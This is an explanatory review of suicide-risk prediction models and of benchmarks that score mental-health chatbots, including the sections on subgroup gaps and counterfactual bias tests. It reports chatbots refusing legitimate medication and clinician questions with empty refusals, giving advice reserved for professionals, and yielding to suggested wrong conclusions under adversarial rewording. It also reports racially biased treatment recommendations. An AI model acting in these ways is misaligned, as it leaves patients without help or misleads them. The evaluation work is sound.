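Coley and colleagues tested their models in the same health systems that had supplied the training data. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested existing models in a new hospital system. The models came from the Mental Health Research Network (MHRN), a research group that draws on records from several US health systems. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports that in the original test, the AUC for suicide attempts after specialty mental health visits was 0.851. The 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk accounted for 43% of the attempts.

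The new data covered 755,322 visits to UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, of which 1,141 (0.15%) were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. Without retraining, the imported models had an AUC of 0.67 in primary care and 0.65 in specialty care. Their sensitivity was 25% in primary care and 3% in specialty care.

The 3% probably makes the specialty model look worse than it is. Josselyn and colleagues counted a visit as flagged only if the model put the probability of an attempt above 50%, and such high predictions are rare. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) analysed network data in which an earlier regression model gave even the riskiest 1% of specialty visits an average probability of only about 15%. A hospital that flagged the top 5% of visits would catch more attempts. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so its fall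 from 0.851 to 0.65 is better evidence that the model transferred badly.

### Positive predictive value when attempts are rare

Even a much better model would produce mostly false alarms at UMass. Suppose it had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. In 100,000 visits, 150 would precede an attempt, and the model would flag 120 of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 99,850 visits, which is about 4,993 false alarms. The positive predictive value is therefore 120/5,113, or 2.3%, meaning that about one flag in 43 would be right. In general,

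PPV = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

where PPV is the positive predictive value and b is again the base rate. With the suicide rates in Coley and colleagues' data and the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, about one flag in 240 would be right for White patients and one in 1,100 for Black patients. A hospital that lowered its cut-off for Black patients would have to accept even more false alarms for each death it anticipated.

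Suicide attempts were more common at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, occurring after 0.6% of mental health visits. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* reports that flagging visits above the 95th percentile of risk there would identify 41.3% of the visits that preceded an attempt, with a positive predictive value of 6.4%. Staff across the region would have to handle a median of 162 alerts per weekday.

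### Results that look too good

Josselyn and colleagues also trained new models on UMass's records. In specialty care, the best ones reached an AUC of 0.98. One of these, built with a decision-tree method called XGBoost, had a sensitivity of 70% and a positive predictive value of 99%. The specialty test set had 151,819 visits, 249 of which preceded an attempt, so the model must have made about 174 correct flags and only about two false alarms. By comparison, Shortreed and colleagues used data from 25.8 million visits, and their best model for predicting attempts within 90 days had an AUC of 0.858. When that model flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of specialty visits, about 11% of its flags were correct.

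One possible explanation is that visits by the same patient ended up in both the training data and the test data. Josselyn and colleagues describe a split "at the patient encounter level", with 42.25% of visits used for training, and mention no step that kept each patient's visits together. If the split ignored patient identity, and a patient in the test set had five other visits, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of those five was in the training set. Someone who attempts suicide may have had several visits in the previous 90 days, all with nearly the same medical history and all labelled as positive. A flexible model could then score well by matching a patient's history to one in the training data, which would not help with a new patient. Coley and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data by patient, and Shortreed and colleagues kept each person's visits together when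 they tuned their models.

This problem makes the benefit of local training hard to judge, but it cannot explain the imported models' poor results, because they were not trained at UMass. The AUC of 0.98 also held only within specialty care. In primary care, the best locally trained model reached 0.80. An XGBoost model trained on specialty visits and tested on primary care visits had an AUC of 0.79 but a sensitivity of zero, because it gave almost no real case a probability above 50%. The type of clinic can therefore matter as much as the patient's ethnicity.

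The UMass data provide little evidence about how well the models work for different ethnic groups. The primary care test set had 3,698 visits by Black patients, but only one Black patient with a suicide attempt. The specialty test set had 12 such patients. Some models had a sensitivity of zero for Black patients, but a model that misses all 12 independent cases could still have a true sensitivity of up to 22%. The researchers combined Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander patients with those of unknown race in an "other" group. More than 80% of that group's visits were by patients of unknown race, so its score is compatible with almost any result for Native American patients.

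### A test in an American Indian population

*Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) had far more relevant data. Working with the White Mountain Apache Tribe, the researchers tested two existing models on 331,588 visits to an Indian Health Service unit in the southwestern United States. About 94% of the 13,761 patients were American Indian or Alaska Native. The researchers expected both models to do worse than in their original populations.

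One model came from Vanderbilt University, where the validation sample had no reported American Indian patients. Its AUC for suicide attempts within 90 days was 0.68 (interval 0.64 to 0.72), about the same as the 0.66 for the clinic's existing screening. The other, the MHRN's primary care model, had an AUC of 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85). The tenth of visits that the MHRN model ranked riskiest included 51.2% of all visits followed by an attempt, compared with 19.6% for the Vanderbilt model.

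The MHRN model had a higher AUC than screening but was not better at every cut-off. At screening's sensitivity of 37%, staff would have had to evaluate about 50 visits per true case with the model and 39 with screening, although the intervals overlapped. The model's advantage was that staff could choose a lower cut-off, but to reach a sensitivity of 70%, they would have had to evaluate about 123 visits per true case.

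Both models were also poorly calibrated at first, meaning their predicted probabilities did not match how often attempts happened. Haroz and colleagues corrected this by recalibrating the models on local data. Recalibration can correct probabilities that are too high or too low, but it does little for a model that ranks patients' risk in the wrong order.

The MHRN's primary care model performed better in a mostly American Indian population (0.81) than at UMass (0.67), where White patients made about 84.5% of the visits, so ethnicity alone does not determine whether a model transfers. The choice of patients may explain part of the difference, because UMass's data included only people with a mental health diagnosis, while the Indian Health Service data also included people without one. A depression diagnosis was the model's most important input, and it helps most when only some patients have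 one.

### Depression in written language

Other models look for depression in what people write. One well-known sign is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". A meta-analysis by Edwards and Holtzman suggested that this weak but well-replicated link is equally strong across ages, genders and types of text, according to *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*.

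*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) found that Facebook posts could predict depression in White participants but not in Black participants. Use of "I" was associated with depression only among White participants, as *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* notes.

The researchers' main explanation was that depression may not show in the language of Black individuals. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) objects that the result may reflect where the posts appeared. Facebook is public, many people consider it taboo to disclose mental illness, and Black users may also have to consider racism when deciding what to post. He would expect them to keep such feelings for more private settings. Posts also give a model little context. Only De Freitas's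 explanation implies that private messages from the same people would reveal their depression.

A language's grammar can also affect which words are signs of depression. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that words for "I" were not an important sign of depression on Weibo. Depressed users there often left out the subject of a sentence, and Chinese speakers sometimes use first-person pronouns to show empathy. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between first-person pronouns and the severity of depression in Korean speakers, who also often omit "I". But all of those patients had bipolar disorder, which could also have weakened the link.

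### Causes of the gaps

Models that rely on medical records use earlier care as evidence of risk. The Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute points out that Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients face barriers to mental health services, and that clinicians are less likely to diagnose and treat them when they do get care. A model whose most important input is a depression diagnosis can therefore rate someone with undiagnosed depression as low risk.

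Lack of access also causes failures that the test doesn't count, because a model that scores visits cannot flag people who never come. In Haroz and colleagues' data, only 280 of 388 suicide attempts occurred within 90 days after a visit at which staff could have intervened. Even a perfect model would have missed the other 28%, and the usual sensitivity figure excludes them.

Patients with no recorded race or ethnicity had the highest suicide rate in Coley and colleagues' data, about twice that of White patients, and one of the lowest AUCs. Walter Wilson, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's council on minority mental health, asked in Psychiatric News whether these patients distrusted the health system or had too few appointments for staff to collect the information. In either case, other parts of their records may also be incomplete.

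Some useful inputs are missing for most patients. In Shortreed and colleagues' training data, only 15.8% of specialty visits and 8.8% of general medical visits had a same-day answer to the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts. The Indian Health Service data had no answers to individual PHQ-9 questions, so the MHRN model ran without some of its intended inputs.

When officials record a suicide as an accident, the model is trained and tested on a wrong label. If they misclassify 40 of a group's 100 suicides, the suicide rate in the training data is 40% too low, and the test counts any correct warning about those 40 people as a false alarm. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a study of death records from 37 states in which a language model identified suicides among Black people significantly better when it used race-specific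 accounts of deaths. This suggests that applying one standard to everyone can miss some people.

It is unclear how much misclassification contributes to the gaps. Shortreed and colleagues cite recent work that found low rates of misclassification overall, but a low overall rate could conceal a higher one in a small group. Records of suicide attempts are also unreliable, because they include some self-harm without suicidal intent and depend on the person receiving care and a clinician choosing the right code.

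The half of Coley and colleagues' data used for training had hundreds of possible inputs but only about ten visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients that preceded a suicide. White patients accounted for 68% of all visits that preceded a suicide. Training a model to do well on average therefore mainly favors patterns found in White patients.

A lack of cases may reduce the performance of more flexible models the most. When Shortreed and colleagues predicted suicide attempts after specialty visits, their random forest had an AUC of 0.805 for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, compared with 0.844 for a combination of logistic regression and a neural network. Its AUC for all patients was 0.846.

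Predictors of suicide can differ between groups. Suicide is more concentrated among young people in American Indian and Alaska Native populations than in the US population as a whole, so a model trained elsewhere may misjudge how age relates to risk. Haroz and colleagues measured how much each input contributed to the Vanderbilt model's performance by shuffling that input's values and seeing how far the AUC fell. Body mass index ranked third in the model's original population but 810th in the new one, and age fell from first to 12th.

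In the MHRN model, diagnoses of depression and drug use disorders stayed among the most important inputs. Haroz and colleagues suspect that this model transferred better than Vanderbilt's because its designers chose inputs with known links to suicide, whereas Vanderbilt's relied more on counts of administrative codes, which vary with each clinic's habits.

These causes need different remedies. More data from the same hospitals would help if there were too few cases, but would only reinforce any bias in how officials classify deaths. Gregory Simon, one of Coley's co-authors, told Psychiatric News that the team could not say which cause was responsible.

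### Studies that found smaller gaps

Some models have performed much more evenly across groups. An audit of a model used by Kaiser Permanente in Washington found no racial or ethnic disparities in its performance, although it predicted suicide attempts rather than the deaths predicted by the models Coley and colleagues tested. Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits*, predicted suicide deaths after 2,069,170 emergency visits with a mental health or self-harm diagnosis. Their model had an AUC of 0.823, and the 5% of visits it ranked as riskiest included 34.8% of those followed by suicide. They describe its performance as similar across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity.

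The emergency setting could help because every patient in that study had just received a relevant diagnosis, so the model depended less on whether the person had seen a psychiatrist in earlier years. But suicide followed only 899 of the visits. If American Indian and Alaska Native patients made up the same share of these cases as in Coley and colleagues' data, there were about six of them, too few to show that the model works equally well for that group.

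Shortreed and colleagues also found that most confidence intervals for different ethnic groups overlapped, but some were very wide, and overlap between such wide intervals is weak evidence of equal performance. Their results for suicide attempts after specialty visits are more convincing, because the AUC of their best overall model, which combined three methods, ranged only from 0.838 to 0.863 across racial and ethnic groups.

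Shortreed and colleagues used almost the same data as Coley and colleagues. Both studies drew on seven health systems over the same years, and the numbers of specialty visits they used to predict suicide deaths differ by fewer than 1,000. The main difference is the outcome. In Shortreed and colleagues' data, suicide attempts followed about 98,000 specialty visits, roughly 31 times as many as deaths did. Their validation set alone had about 350 visits followed by attempts among American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 2,080 among Black patients. Coley and colleagues' test half had only about 10 and 30 visits followed by deaths in those groups. For deaths, Shortreed and colleagues had too few cases to calculate confidence intervals for either group, so their study does not contradict the gaps Coley and colleagues found.

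Whether a study's results look reassuring also depends on the metric. In *Performance of a Prediction Model of Suicide Attempts Across Race and Ethnicity*, Papini, Hsin and colleagues (2023) tested an existing model on 1.4 million visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.85 that changed little between groups. But at a specificity of 95%, sensitivity ranged from 28% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients (interval 22% to 36%) to 48% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (35% to 60%). The group with the lowest sensitivity also had the highest rate of attempts, at 19.3 per 1,000 visits compared with 6.5 overall.

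The results for American Indian and Alaska Native patients show how much depends on the outcome, the model and the metric:

| Study | Outcome within 90 days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coley and colleagues | Death | AUC 0.60 (logistic regression) or 0.64 (random forest) |
| Shortreed and colleagues | Attempt, after specialty visits | AUC 0.82 (random forest) or 0.84 (neural network) |
| Papini and colleagues | Attempt | Sensitivity 28% at 95% specificity |
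| Haroz and colleagues, MHRN model | Attempt | AUC 0.81 |
| Haroz and colleagues, Vanderbilt model | Attempt | AUC 0.68 |

Gaps can also run in the other direction. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* found that staff at Vanderbilt's hospitals would need to screen 176 Black patients in the highest risk group to find one who would attempt suicide, compared with 373 White patients. A flag was more likely to be correct for Black patients, but these figures do not measure how many Black patients the model missed.

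A model that predicts suicide attempts well may not predict suicide deaths well, because the groups at higher risk differ. In Shortreed and colleagues' validation data, attempts followed 0.71% of women's specialty visits and 0.55% of men's, but deaths followed men's visits more than twice as often as women's. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had a higher attempt rate than White patients but a lower recorded death rate. Haroz and colleagues tested the MHRN's model for deaths in their American Indian population and found an AUC of 0.86 (0.78 to 0.92). However, only 18 of the people who died had a visit in the previous 90 days at which staff could have intervened.

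## What mental health question sets measure

Researchers can check a suicide prediction model against what later happened to the patients. For chatbots, they usually have only a question set and a predetermined standard for good answers. The meaning of a score depends on where the questions came from and how that standard was set.

Four recent question sets range from textbook knowledge to handling a conversation. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on material from psychiatry textbooks and casebooks. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that patients posted online. HealthBench-Psych (Flathers and colleagues) scores replies to conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's general health benchmark. OpenAI then released a dedicated mental health set in September 2026, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

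| Question set | Items | Source of the items | Standard for a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsychiatryBench | 5,188 questions | Textbooks and casebooks | Reference answers based on the books |
| CounselBench | 100 questions, plus 120 designed to provoke errors | Patients' forum posts; mental health professionals | Ratings by mental health professionals |
| HealthBench-Psych | 610 conversations | Synthetic conversations in HealthBench | Physicians' criteria for each conversation |
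| MentalHealthBench | 1,215 conversations | Synthetic conversations in 19 languages | 5,262 weighted criteria, developed with over 80 licensed experts |

OpenAI's announcement gives the number of experts. The other figures for MentalHealthBench come from DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a Chinese news brief written by a language model.

### Textbook cases

PsychiatryBench has 11 tasks, including diagnosis, choice of treatment, follow-up and exam questions. For most of them, an automated judge scored how closely a model's answer matched the reference answer. Of the 15 models in the main comparison, GPT-5 had the highest average (84.5%), just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode (83.7%). The lowest average was 72.3%.

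GPT-5 scored 96.1% on questions about a case that develops over time, but when asked to name all of a patient's specific disorders, it gave exactly the right list only 45% of the time. That measure is strict, since a model with an independent 77% chance of getting each of three diagnoses right would get the whole list right in only 46% of cases. Still, the weakness is hard to see in the overall average, which is the mean of 12 columns of results. Without the two columns for classifying disorders, GPT-5's average would be 88.7%.

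MedGemma, a smaller model trained on medical text, averaged only 78.5% but by one measure was better than GPT-5 at naming specific disorders. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added diagnoses, was 0.69, compared with 0.52 for GPT-5.

Fouda and colleagues warn of gaps in clinical safety, particularly in follow-up and management. These gaps are hard to see in the best models' scores. GPT-5 scored 90.0% for treatment follow-up and 87.9% for management plans, while GPT-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored 64.5% and 72.2%. An answer that is 90% similar to the reference can still be unsafe, for example if a treatment plan matches in almost every detail but omits the suicide risk assessment.

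The test covers only adult psychiatry. Fouda and colleagues excluded children and adolescents because their development calls for a separate framework. They also left out psychotherapy, counselling and how to manage a conversation. A score of 84.5% is therefore no evidence of how a chatbot would treat a distressed 15-year-old.

### Questions from patients

Li and colleagues took their 100 main questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer anonymous posts. They chose 20 topics and, for each, the five questions whose answers had the most upvotes. GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, answered every question, and the researchers added the most popular answer by a human therapist. Five mental health professionals rated each answer without knowing who had written it. In total, 100 professionals completed 2,000 evaluations.

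| Model | Overall quality (1 to 5) | Empathy (1 to 5) | Flagged for unauthorised medical advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 8% |

Llama 3.3 clearly rated highest on quality, but raters also flagged it most often for advice that only a licensed professional should give, such as recommending a therapy technique. GPT-4 explicitly declined to answer about a third of the time and recommended seeing a professional, which probably lowered its quality rating. A clinic that chose by overall quality would therefore have picked the model flagged most often for giving advice reserved for professionals.

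The 20 topics include depression, trauma, eating disorders and domestic violence, but not psychosis, bipolar disorder or suicide. Some, such as professional ethics, are hardly clinical. Choosing the questions with the most popular answers probably favoured common problems. The people who posted were anonymous, so nobody can break the results down by age or ethnicity unless the posts mention them.

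For the second part of CounselBench, ten professionals wrote 120 questions intended to trigger mistakes they had seen in the first part. Nine models gave 1,080 answers, and expert raters found that different models were prone to different mistakes. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because its questions are deliberately difficult.

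### Conversations scored by rubric

OpenAI built the original HealthBench with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Flathers and colleagues used a language model to screen all 5,000 of its conversations for those about mental health. Three clinicians then reviewed the candidates without seeing the model's labels. The clinicians also reviewed 150 conversations that the model had rejected. They accepted 9 of these (6%), which was over the 5% limit, so the team searched the rejected conversations again.

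A reply's score is

score = (points for all criteria that apply) / (total of all positive points)

where harmful behaviour can have negative points. Suppose a new mother writes that she can't sleep and that her baby would be better off without her. The rubric might give 10 points for asking about suicidal thoughts and 5 each for acknowledging her exhaustion, giving sound advice on sleep and suggesting a doctor's appointment. A reply that did everything except ask about suicide would score 15/25, or 60%.

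The best models in HealthBench-Psych averaged about 0.62. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.627, GPT-5.5 scored 0.624 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.620, and these three were statistically tied with Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A reply could lose points for failing to ask about suicide or for leaving out a minor detail, so an average of 0.62 doesn't mean that 38% of the replies were unsafe.

Poor performance on a topic with few conversations may also barely change the average score. The largest category, mental health around pregnancy and birth, had 112 of the 610 conversations. Psychosis was not among the nine largest categories, and only 19 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm. If a model's score on those 19 fell from 0.6 to 0.1, its overall score would fall by about 0.016, less than the margin of error of about 0.02.

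In their main results, Flathers and colleagues give each model one score for the full set and another for a harder subset of 119 conversations, but no scores for patient groups. They released the replies and grades, so others can calculate scores by topic, but the small number of conversations per topic would make those scores imprecise. If scores varied as much within topics as across the whole set, the margin of error for the 19 conversations about suicide and self-harm would be about 0.12, larger than the overall gap between the first- and fourteenth-ranked models.

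MentalHealthBench has more potential for comparing groups. DoNews reports that it has four types of user, including adolescents, adults and caregivers. If the conversations were split equally among these types, each would have about 300. If they were also split equally among the 19 languages, each combination of user type and language would have only about 16. A chatbot that handled all 16 safely could still fail in as many as 17% of such conversations.

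OpenAI also wanted its new benchmark to cover more than emergencies, which it says most evaluations in this field have focused on. Its examples include everyday stress, a difficult relationship and supporting someone else. This wider range is more like real use, but it gives crises less weight in the average. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on two newer models, has separate sections on MentalHealthBench, tests with adversarial simulated users, and safe replies to users under 18.

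### When the item differs from the clinical task

The clinician who wrote a casebook entry has already questioned the patient, decided which facts matter and put them in order. A chatbot often starts with a sentence like "I can't be bothered with anything lately" and has to find out the rest. A model could identify depression from a complete case history but fail to ask a user the questions that would reveal it.

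A chatbot may recognise danger without acting on it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Such a chatbot would get full marks on a question that tests only whether it can tell if a message suggests suicide risk.

CounselBench comes closer to the clinical task because the model has to write a reply to a real person's question. Li and colleagues point out that some online services work this way, with one question, one answer and little follow-up, so the format suits them well. It is less suitable for ChatGPT, where users can keep talking. Flathers and colleagues include earlier turns of a conversation but still score only one reply.

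*A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (2025) found that such datasets represent few cultures and languages and seldom follow patients over time. A test built from them may therefore leave out how a relapse develops, or how someone from a culture missing from the data describes distress.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Casebook authors choose cases that teach something, so the cases usually have an answer. Test designers also have a reason to avoid ambiguity, because a conventional answer key allows only one correct option per question. But clinicians often have to decide with incomplete information, and competent clinicians may decide differently.

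Suppose a man with schizophrenia has stopped taking his medication. He says he feels well and has no thoughts of harming anyone, but he lives alone and has relapsed before. Of ten clinicians, five would see him within two days, four would send a crisis team today and one would wait a week. A conventional answer key would mark sending the crisis team as wrong, the same as an option no clinician chose, such as discharging him. More likely, the designers would drop the question. The benchmark would then include fewer patients like him, and a high score would be weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles them.

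Stanford's MENTAT dataset includes such questions. Each has five answer options, and the questions on triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) and documentation are ambiguous by design. Their soft labels preserve the differences in clinicians' preferences instead of reducing them to one right answer. In the example above, a soft label could give 0.5 to an appointment within two days, 0.4 to the crisis team, 0.1 to waiting and 0 to discharge. An evaluator could then distinguish a model's defensible choice from one that no clinician would make.

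Soft labels are still a limited measure of safety because they record which options clinicians prefer, not how much harm each option could do. If the man is about to relapse, waiting a week could be far worse than sending a crisis team he turns out not to need.

The PsychiatryBench results suggest that ambiguity is also a practical problem for models. Fouda and colleagues attribute models' poor results in naming specific disorders to overlapping symptoms and to patients having several disorders at once. Both are common in psychiatry, so a test limited to patients with one clear diagnosis would make models look better than they are.

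### Items in the training data

Contamination can raise a score without making a model any better with new patients. If a model has memorised a share c of the items and would answer a share t of the others correctly, its score is

S = c + (1 − c)·t

A model that has memorised 30% of a test and has a true ability of 80% scores 86%. One with a true ability of 50% scores 65%. The weaker model gains more, so the 30-point difference between them shrinks to 21 points. If only one model has seen the items, contamination can also reverse the ranking.

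All these sets carry this risk to some degree. PsychiatryBench draws on well-known books, such as *DSM-5 Clinical Cases* and *100 Cases in Psychiatry*, which may be in many models' training data. The CounselChat questions and the therapists' answers were public before 2022. OpenAI has published HealthBench's conversations and rubrics, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have used the benchmark in their reports on new models. Such reporting gives developers a reason to improve their scores, even if they never train on the items.

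Falling scores on HealthBench-Psych are some evidence against growing contamination. In each of three model families, the newest model that Flathers and colleagues tested scored lower than the one before it. Kimi K3 scored 0.059 lower than Kimi K2.6, Claude Fable 5 0.029 lower than Claude Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.014 lower than GPT-5.5, although the last difference was marginal. Increasing memorisation should have raised scores. But the newer models could have memorised more and still become worse at the conversations for other reasons, so the lower scores don't rule out contamination.

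Memorisation matters most for patients who differ from the published case. A model may reproduce a casebook's diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a woman but fail to identify the disorder in a teenager who describes the same symptoms in slang. Testers can check for this failure by writing new cases or changing old ones.

### Changing familiar medical questions

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, tested 15 models by changing existing questions about general medicine, not mental health. One source was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, for which they added a sixteenth model. The models' median score on the original questions was 86%.

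The researchers first told the models that more than one option could be correct, without changing the medical facts. The median score fell only to 80%, and four models still scored over 90%. But the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 fell by more than 35%, so their earlier scores had depended heavily on the instructions.

For each model, the researchers then took 100 questions it had answered correctly and let an AI agent change them over up to five rounds. The agent could reword the question, add answer options or irrelevant details, suggest a wrong conclusion or insert a physically impossible measurement. It chose each new change based on the model's replies. The median model ended up answering 94% of these questions wrong, and even the most robust, o4-mini, got 69% wrong.

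These figures do not measure error rates in ordinary use, because the agent was trying to cause errors and had several chances. If each round had an independent 43% chance of causing an error, 94% of the questions would fail within five rounds. The true effect per round was probably larger, because most models failed within three. Some correct answers may also have been lucky guesses that a model would have got wrong if asked the same question again. The most effective change was to invert the question, which patients seldom do.

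Pan and colleagues suggest that the high original scores may reflect superficial memorisation. A model could also know the medicine but be easily distracted or too willing to accept a suggestion. Someone with paranoid beliefs might surround a question with irrelevant details and a confident wrong conclusion, and a chatbot that changes its answer in response could be dangerous whichever explanation is right.

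The researchers found a similar weakness with 192 conversations from HealthBench, where the best model initially scored only 42%. They chose criteria that each of the six best models had met. After the agent's changes, the models violated those criteria 76% of the time on average. Switching from MedQA's exam questions to HealthBench's open conversations also changed the models' rankings, even before the agent altered anything. MedGemma did relatively better on HealthBench, and GPT-4o did relatively worse.

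### What a low or high score supports

Question sets still have a place in safety testing because a chatbot needs knowledge to give safe advice. For example, it can't warn a user who has signs of mania if it doesn't know what they are. The newer sets are closer to real use than exams are, since they score what a chatbot writes to someone who needs help. Models can also do well in more demanding tests, as Vowels and colleagues found in high-risk conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated patients. The researchers had compared these simulated conversations with real ones.

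Rankings can be reliable as well. Flathers and colleagues used three automated judges from different companies, and any two of them disagreed about the order of only 5 to 7 of the 190 possible pairs of models. They agreed much less about the scores, which averaged about 0.60 across all models with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and 0.48 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Calling any chatbot that scores above 0.55 safe would make little sense, because whether it passed might depend on the judge.

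A ranking that is stable across judges may still change with the questions. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used 809 measures of how AI affects people to test ten models in simulated conversations. The rankings changed with the choice of benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each measure. The spread in the models' scores was 38.6 points for avoiding harmful behaviour and 15.9 for being helpful. A score that combines the two can therefore rank a more helpful model above a safer one.

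A low score is often a good reason not to use a model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.176 on HealthBench-Psych is so far below the others that a clinic could reject it without further tests. When scores are closer, it helps to read the failures before rejecting a model. Claude Opus 5 gave empty refusals to 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. These scored near or below zero, and without them its average would have been 0.631, not 0.620. A refusal can leave a patient without help, but it needs a different remedy from harmful advice.

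A high score is evidence that a model can answer similar questions well about the kinds of patient in the set. It is a reason to go on to test the model's conduct. Flathers and colleagues write that their scores "should not be read as evidence that any model is safe" for mental health support or crisis response.

Failing a knowledge test can be more informative about a chatbot's safety than passing it. Suppose half of all chatbots are safe, and 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones pass the test. A pass raises the probability that a chatbot is safe only from 50% to 54%, because most unsafe chatbots pass too, while a fail lowers it to 20%. If the unsafe chatbots are dangerous only to people with psychosis, and the test has no questions about psychosis, safe and unsafe chatbots might pass equally often. The probability would then stay at 50% whatever the score.

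## Differences by ethnicity, gender, age and language in chatbot replies

Most benchmark questions include little information about the person asking, so a chatbot's score on them cannot show whether it would treat two people with the same problem differently. A counterfactual test can detect such differences by changing only one trait of the patient and comparing the replies. If the replies differ by more than chance, the changed trait caused the difference. The subgroup gaps in suicide prediction, by contrast, could have several causes at once.

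### How a counterfactual test works

Suppose a tester takes the message "I've stopped going to work and I can't see the point of any of it" and makes two versions, one beginning "I'm White" and the other "I'm Black". The tester sends each version to the chatbot ten times in separate conversations, and a reply passes if it asks about suicidal thoughts. Eight replies to the first version pass and six to the second. This is weak evidence of a difference, because a gap of two or more would occur 46% of the time even if every reply had the same 70% chance of passing.

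The tester therefore repeats the procedure with 50 different messages and finds average pass rates of 80% and 72%. If the messages are about equally difficult, the gap on a single message varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 19 points. The standard error of the average gap is then 19/√50, or 2.7 points. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from about 3 to 13 points, so the chatbot probably does ask Black users less often.

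Some researchers instead count how often the answer changes when the trait changes. That figure means little without the noise floor, which is how often the answer changes when the same message is sent twice. If a chatbot asks about suicide 80% of the time, two replies to the same message will differ in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the two versions of the message have pass rates p and q, the share of changed answers exceeds their average noise floor by only (p − q)². In the example, the eight-point gap raises the share of changed answers by only 0.6 points, so a tester who counted only changed answers could easily overlook it.

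*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which the noise floors of six models acting as clinical agents ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

### Psychiatric diagnosis and treatment

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) reports a test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3, on ten psychiatric cases. One version of each case gave no sign of the patient's race, one used a name common among Black Americans, and a third used that name and stated that the patient was Black. Two psychologists rated the answers for bias from 0 to 3. Most diagnosis scores were 1.5 or below, according to *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*. For treatment, most models scored 2.0 or above in the schizophrenia and anxiety cases, according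 to TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*.

Some of the differences could matter a great deal to a patient. Claude suggested guardianship for depression only when the case stated that the patient was Black. ChatGPT and NewMes-15 recommended medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder only when the case did not state the patient's race. However, the psychologists scored 120 answers from four models on three versions of ten cases, so each model answered each version of a case only once. A single answer cannot show whether ChatGPT omitted the medication because of the patient's race or sometimes omits it regardless.

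In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) used far more cases. They wrote 1,152 patient descriptions and asked ten model configurations to give a single diagnosis for each. Half the descriptions were clear cases of anorexia nervosa, and the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. The other half were ambiguous, and the diagnoses depended heavily on the patient's ethnicity. The table gives the share of ambiguous cases that received each diagnosis. The depression figure for Asian patients is derived from the others, because every group had the same number of cases.

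| Patient | Anorexia nervosa | Major depression |
|---|---:|---:|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |

A benchmark made up of the clear cases would have found no bias at all.

The averages in the table also do not show differences within each group. The models never diagnosed depression in White women (0 of 720 answers), so they must have diagnosed it in about half of the White men. McCalla and colleagues let the effect of ethnicity differ by gender and found that Black men had lower odds of a depression diagnosis than White men (odds ratio 0.48), so the entire excess among Black patients came from women. Zero counts like the one for White women make some of the other estimates for combinations of traits unstable.

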